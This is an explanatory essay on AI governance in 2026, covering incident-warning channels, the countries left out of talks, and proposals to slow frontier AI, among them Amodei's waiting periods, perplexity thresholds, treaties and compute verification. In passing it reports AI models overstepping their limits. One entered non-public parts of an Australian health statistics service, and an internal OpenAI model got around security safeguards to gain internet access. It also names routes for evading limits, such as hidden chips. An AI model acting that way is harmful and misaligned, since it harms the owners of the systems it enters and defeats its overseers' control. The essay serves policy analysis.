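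The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 is the best historical support for Chatham House's argument. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident for almost three days, and Sweden detected the radiation first. By September, governments had adopted a convention that obliges countries to warn others quickly of accidents that could affect them across a border, and it took effect a month later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages had taken many hours to arrive. But SALT I came a decade after that crisis, and no comparable emergency forced it.

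Chernobyl also shows that earlier work can help governments agree quickly. The accident made them willing to sign, but they could act within months partly because experts had already worked out much of the text. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985.

This is a good reason to make small agreements now. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Without access to anyone's model weights, the two governments could, for instance, define five or six kinds of incident that always require an alert, name the officials who will answer, and hold a drill twice a year.

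Small agreements can also become an excuse for avoiding larger ones. After the Geneva talks, the campaigner Beatrice Fihn complained that governments were postponing the problem for two more years. The incident channel seems less likely to have this effect, since the US and China were not about to sign a binding treaty that it could displace.

Waiting for a crisis is riskier with AI than it was with nuclear power. After Chernobyl, governments still controlled every reactor and could make them safer. If open-weight models cause a crisis, a treaty could restrict later models but not recall the ones already released.

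### The countries left out

Most countries have no part in the US–China talks or the testing network. Kenya was the only African country among the network's ten founding members, and none were from Latin America. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Chatham House observes that many governments in the Global South put access to computing power, data and AI systems ahead of strict rules, partly because they depend on the United States or China for the technology.

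The exclusion has practical disadvantages even for a rich country with a testing institute. According to EconoTimes, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The new channel would not have helped Australia, because it connects only the United States and China.

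Small groups negotiate faster, and the United States and China might never have agreed on a channel if 191 other governments had taken part. But the two countries could negotiate alone and still warn others about AI incidents. The nuclear accident convention requires a country to notify every state that its accident may affect, including states without reactors. The same duty for AI incidents would be a small burden on the two powers, and it would warn countries that cannot test frontier models themselves.

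## Proposals to slow AI development so that safeguards can catch up

Governance could also keep pace if AI companies improved their models more slowly. Gary Marchant had considered this highly unlikely for any very valuable technology, but in autumn 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for it. They call it pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safeguards can catch up.

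### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's first essay

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that this made little sense at the time because developers would not have known how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger.

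This argument applies more to safety researchers than to governments. In March 2023 the EU had not yet agreed on any duties for general-purpose models, so its legislators could have used another six months even if researchers could not. Amodei now says extra time could also be used for public deliberation.

Amodei published the essay on 12 September 2026. Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that a more capable group of agents could soon take over computers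 across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take in a different order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done, so that outsiders can verify any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because of competition law.
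3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In his second essay, Amodei describes this step as working with China on safety while keeping US export controls.

Other companies responded quickly. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed with Amodei. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use, had come out against slowing down.

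The White House did not join the calls for a slowdown. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and called the fears a hoax the next day. The accord that Trump and six companies signed later that month covers controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development.

### Five principles for a law

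On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a US law for companies at or near the frontier. It would have five elements:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations test the models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
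- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents AI systems from taking over AI research completely.
- Companies cannot train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power over internal models goes well beyond the aviation-style system that Amodei proposed in June, which focused on releases. This power would have covered the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret, as the order against Claude Fable 5 seemed to many people. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still supports the power and prefers it to leaving the decision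 to the companies (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. If Congress got the details wrong, California or New York could correct them without waiting for Congress.

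### How the speed limit would work

A law could hardly ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have used it for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer.

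Lawmakers would have to define several of these terms carefully. A company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into ten small ones, none of them "significantly greater". It could also claim that a model was still in training, so that the 60 days had not begun. Some research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and a better research assistant.

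OpenAI has proposed a way to measure whether one model is significantly more capable than another, and Amodei gave the company credit for it in his essay. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of p_i each time, then

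perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i )

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3. Developers can calculate perplexity soon after a model's initial training on text, and it does not depend on a set of tasks that soon become too easy for models. But comparing models from different developers is fair only if every developer uses the same text, divides it into pieces in a comparable way, and has kept it out of the training data.

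Perplexity has an advantage over compute thresholds because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. For this reason, someone at METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better measure than computation alone. Perplexity's main weakness is that it ignores gains from later trial-and-error training and from longer computation on each answer.

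In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, even a complete freeze on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models, especially since companies under a perplexity cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

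### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research, but may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research.

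Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Staff have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, partly by using its own models. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them as easily as it changed its earlier promise to pause.

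Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors do not appear to punish every act of restraint, though one day's trading proves little, and they may simply have thought that the delay made harsh regulation less likely.

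Critics think the measures will achieve very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises a comparison he made after the September essay. He had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, but he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. If AI needs six more generations of models to escape human control, a 14-day wait for each one gains 84 days in total, an estimate Häggström considers generous.

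Computer modelling supports him. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The 126 days are about a third of the 360 that Häggström's method gives for six generations.

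Researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, so how much the wait slows them depends heavily on its length. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, a model that is t days behind has a horizon 2^(−t/129) times as long as the newest one's. After 14 days the horizon is about 7% shorter, which researchers would barely notice. After 60 days it is 28% shorter, and after 90 days 38%.

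The six-week delay seems to matter even less. Lifland reports that his group estimated the gain at only two or three days using its model, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the training run that starts in January will benefit from whatever they find.

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much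 smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need specified safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A limit defined relative to people could last longer than a fixed number, but developers would first have to agree on how to compare AI with people.

### Plans for a much longer slowdown

Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. They expect a pause to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and they would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, they would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

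The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's group expects researchers to need many years before they can align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a slowdown by the US alone cannot be long enough. Nobody has good evidence on how long the research will take, which is a reason to prefer a plan that governments can extend if two years are not enough.

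AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, the kind of deal the group hopes for. In it, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's computing power.

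Lifland names a draft treaty as an acceptable alternative. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous progress but keep today's useful AI applications available. The main limits are:

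- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. This is a tenth of the amount at which the EU's stricter duties begin, and a hundredth of California's threshold.
- Developers may train with 10^22 to 10^24 operations only under monitoring.
- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Members ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and can demand an inspection if they suspect a violation.

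Without the ban on research, the limit on training would not stay effective for long. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in 2.1 years. The treaty would then permit models that it was meant to prevent.

The table compares the proposals. The first three estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The group also wants a longer slowdown, though it has published the model for others to try.

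| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of one generation's initial training | Anthropic | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model for capability research | Anthropic; METR's embedded team might notice a breach | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
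| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | The same, at every US frontier company | A government agency | 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The development of superintelligence | The United States, China and other countries | About 13 years |
| The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | No fixed end |

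The proposals that one company or legislature could adopt soon would give safeguards weeks or months to catch up, while those that would give them years need an agreement that the two governments have not begun to negotiate. Amodei's fifth principle could gain more time than his waiting period, because a capability threshold has no expiry date. The amount of time would depend on where Congress sets the thresholds and how strictly an agency applies them.

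### What halving the speed would do for lawmakers

Suppose that governments or companies do manage to slow AI progress to half its present speed for 24 months, so that the doubling time goes from d to 2d. The number of doublings they avoid is

24/d − 24/(2d) = 12/d

If the time horizon now doubles every 4.24 months, halving the speed of development would allow about 2.8 doublings in two years. A 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 85 hours in that time, compared with about 600 at the present speed.

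AI would take 24 months to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in 12. Lawmakers would therefore gain up to 12 months, but less time for capabilities that are already close.

| Growth in the time horizon | Arrives at the present speed | Arrives with the slowdown | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.2 months | 8.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 4-fold | 8.5 months | 17 months | 8.5 months |
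| 8-fold | 12.7 months | 24.7 months | 12 months |
| 32-fold | 21.2 months | 33.2 months | 12 months |

California's SB 53 imposed its first duties 12 months after it was introduced. If a dangerous capability is two doublings away, a law introduced today on the same timeline would take effect too late at the present speed of progress, but five months early with the slowdown. A law on the 22-month timeline of New York's RAISE Act would be too late either way, and one that took as long as the EU's AI Act would be far too late even with the slowdown. For only one doubling to occur before a 24-month law took effect, progress would have to be almost six times slower than it is now.

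METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they used to. Slowing to half speed would therefore only restore the earlier pace, and most legislatures were already falling behind then.

### What inspectors can count and what they cannot see

A country will slow down for long only if it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Chips are the easiest thing to count. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says it is. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because 100,000 H100 chips and their cooling equipment need around 150 megawatts, roughly as much power as 120,000 American homes use.

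Inspectors can roughly estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they run. At 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, 100,000 H100s need about a month to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so inspectors would have time to notice. But the same chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in under ten hours. A data centre legally used to answer customers' questions all day could be used for a prohibited training run overnight. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips are doing, for instance by examining logs and repeating random parts of a calculation to see if the results match.

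A strict limit also requires a very complete count of chips. If a country had a million such chips and hid 1% of them, the hidden chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days. The 16 chips that the treaty lets people keep without registration would need at least five years. A single secret run of this size would not produce a dangerous model today, but it might after algorithms have improved for several years.

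Better algorithms are much harder to detect than chips. A researcher can work one out on paper and send it in a short message. Research done by AI is also hard to detect, because a model designing its successor runs on the same chips and uses power in the same way as one writing customers' software. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, someone needs to see what a company's employees and agents ask its newest model to do. Evaluators embedded at an American company could check this. But Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or American ones at a laboratory in Shanghai, would learn a great deal that the host government wants to keep secret.

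This may be why the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computation that companies spend on AI research, rather than wait for evaluators to judge whether each model is safe enough. Inspectors can at least measure computation, although they still have to find out what it was used for. A cap also affects research whether AIs or humans do it, since both need computation for their experiments.

### Objections and replies

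The most common objection is that China would gain ground. If US developers halved their speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, the US lead, measured in months of normal progress, would shrink by half a month every month. A lead of any given length would therefore disappear in twice that time. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so the lead would probably last no more than one to two years. If the better measure is the three-month gap between the best closed models and China's best open-weight model, it would last only six months.

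Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn partly from American models and rely heavily on foreign chip technology. Amodei would also try to lengthen the American lead through tighter export controls, and he supports three bills on them. The United States could then slow down to test a model more carefully without losing much. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war.

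Export controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. He suggests that the United States offer a mutual deal and threaten to restrict trade if China refuses. Plan A gives China a better reason to agree, because its companies could catch up, but it gives up the American lead that Amodei wants to protect. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends starting with smaller steps, such as defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. These steps would not slow AI development, but they would help each government judge whether the other is serious.

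Other critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. Scientific American reported similar doubts when Anthropic discussed a coordinated pause in June, days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei was very concerned about AI in September, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

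In his second essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism. He asks for a law that the government could enforce against Anthropic and that would exempt companies far from the frontier. But a speed limit at the frontier could still preserve the current ranking of companies, in which Anthropic does very well. The public can judge the proposal without settling Amodei's motives. A legislature can ask whether the rule would make sense if a competitor had suggested it, and can give the decisions to an agency that the companies don't control.

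Delay could also cost lives and economic growth. Amodei feels this strongly, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, postponing it by a year costs 10 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than

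10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

Anyone who agrees with Amodei that the time could greatly reduce a serious risk should support the delay, even if AI would save several times as many lives, but anyone who thinks the danger is practically zero, or that researchers would waste the extra year, should oppose it. The actual loss is probably smaller, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still need years of trials.

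Emre Kazim objects that collective restraint requires companies to act against their commercial interests. His objection is strongest for voluntary promises. Anthropic's 14-day wait could easily end if a competitor used its own newest models for research from the first day. A US law would be easier to enforce, because it would apply to only about five frontier developers, two of which already host outside evaluators. The objection remains very hard to answer for restraint between countries. Governments could probably enforce a limit on large training runs, but no one has shown how to enforce a limit on research.

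Some people worry that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from harm that AI already does. A waiting period for frontier models does not help a job applicant rejected by a faulty system, and Congress has limited time. But slower progress could also ease some ordinary problems. josefely (2026) writes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that many people support a slowdown because they fear for jobs, and cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Amodei's requirement to disclose serious incidents would also help regulators deal with present harms. Separate laws on hiring, credit and similar uses would probably address those harms better, and legislators can pass them more slowly.

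### Whether development had slowed by December

OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some training by December, but no public measurement showed that progress had slowed. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed a slower pace 11 weeks earlier.

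The available measurements could not yet have detected even a large slowdown. In the 84 days between 12 September and 5 December, time horizons would have grown by about 57% at the usual speed and about 25% at half speed. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for individual leading models. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures may make a slowdown easier to detect if other developers do the same.

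Anthropic's next decision is due in January. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He has not published the standard he will use to judge that progress.
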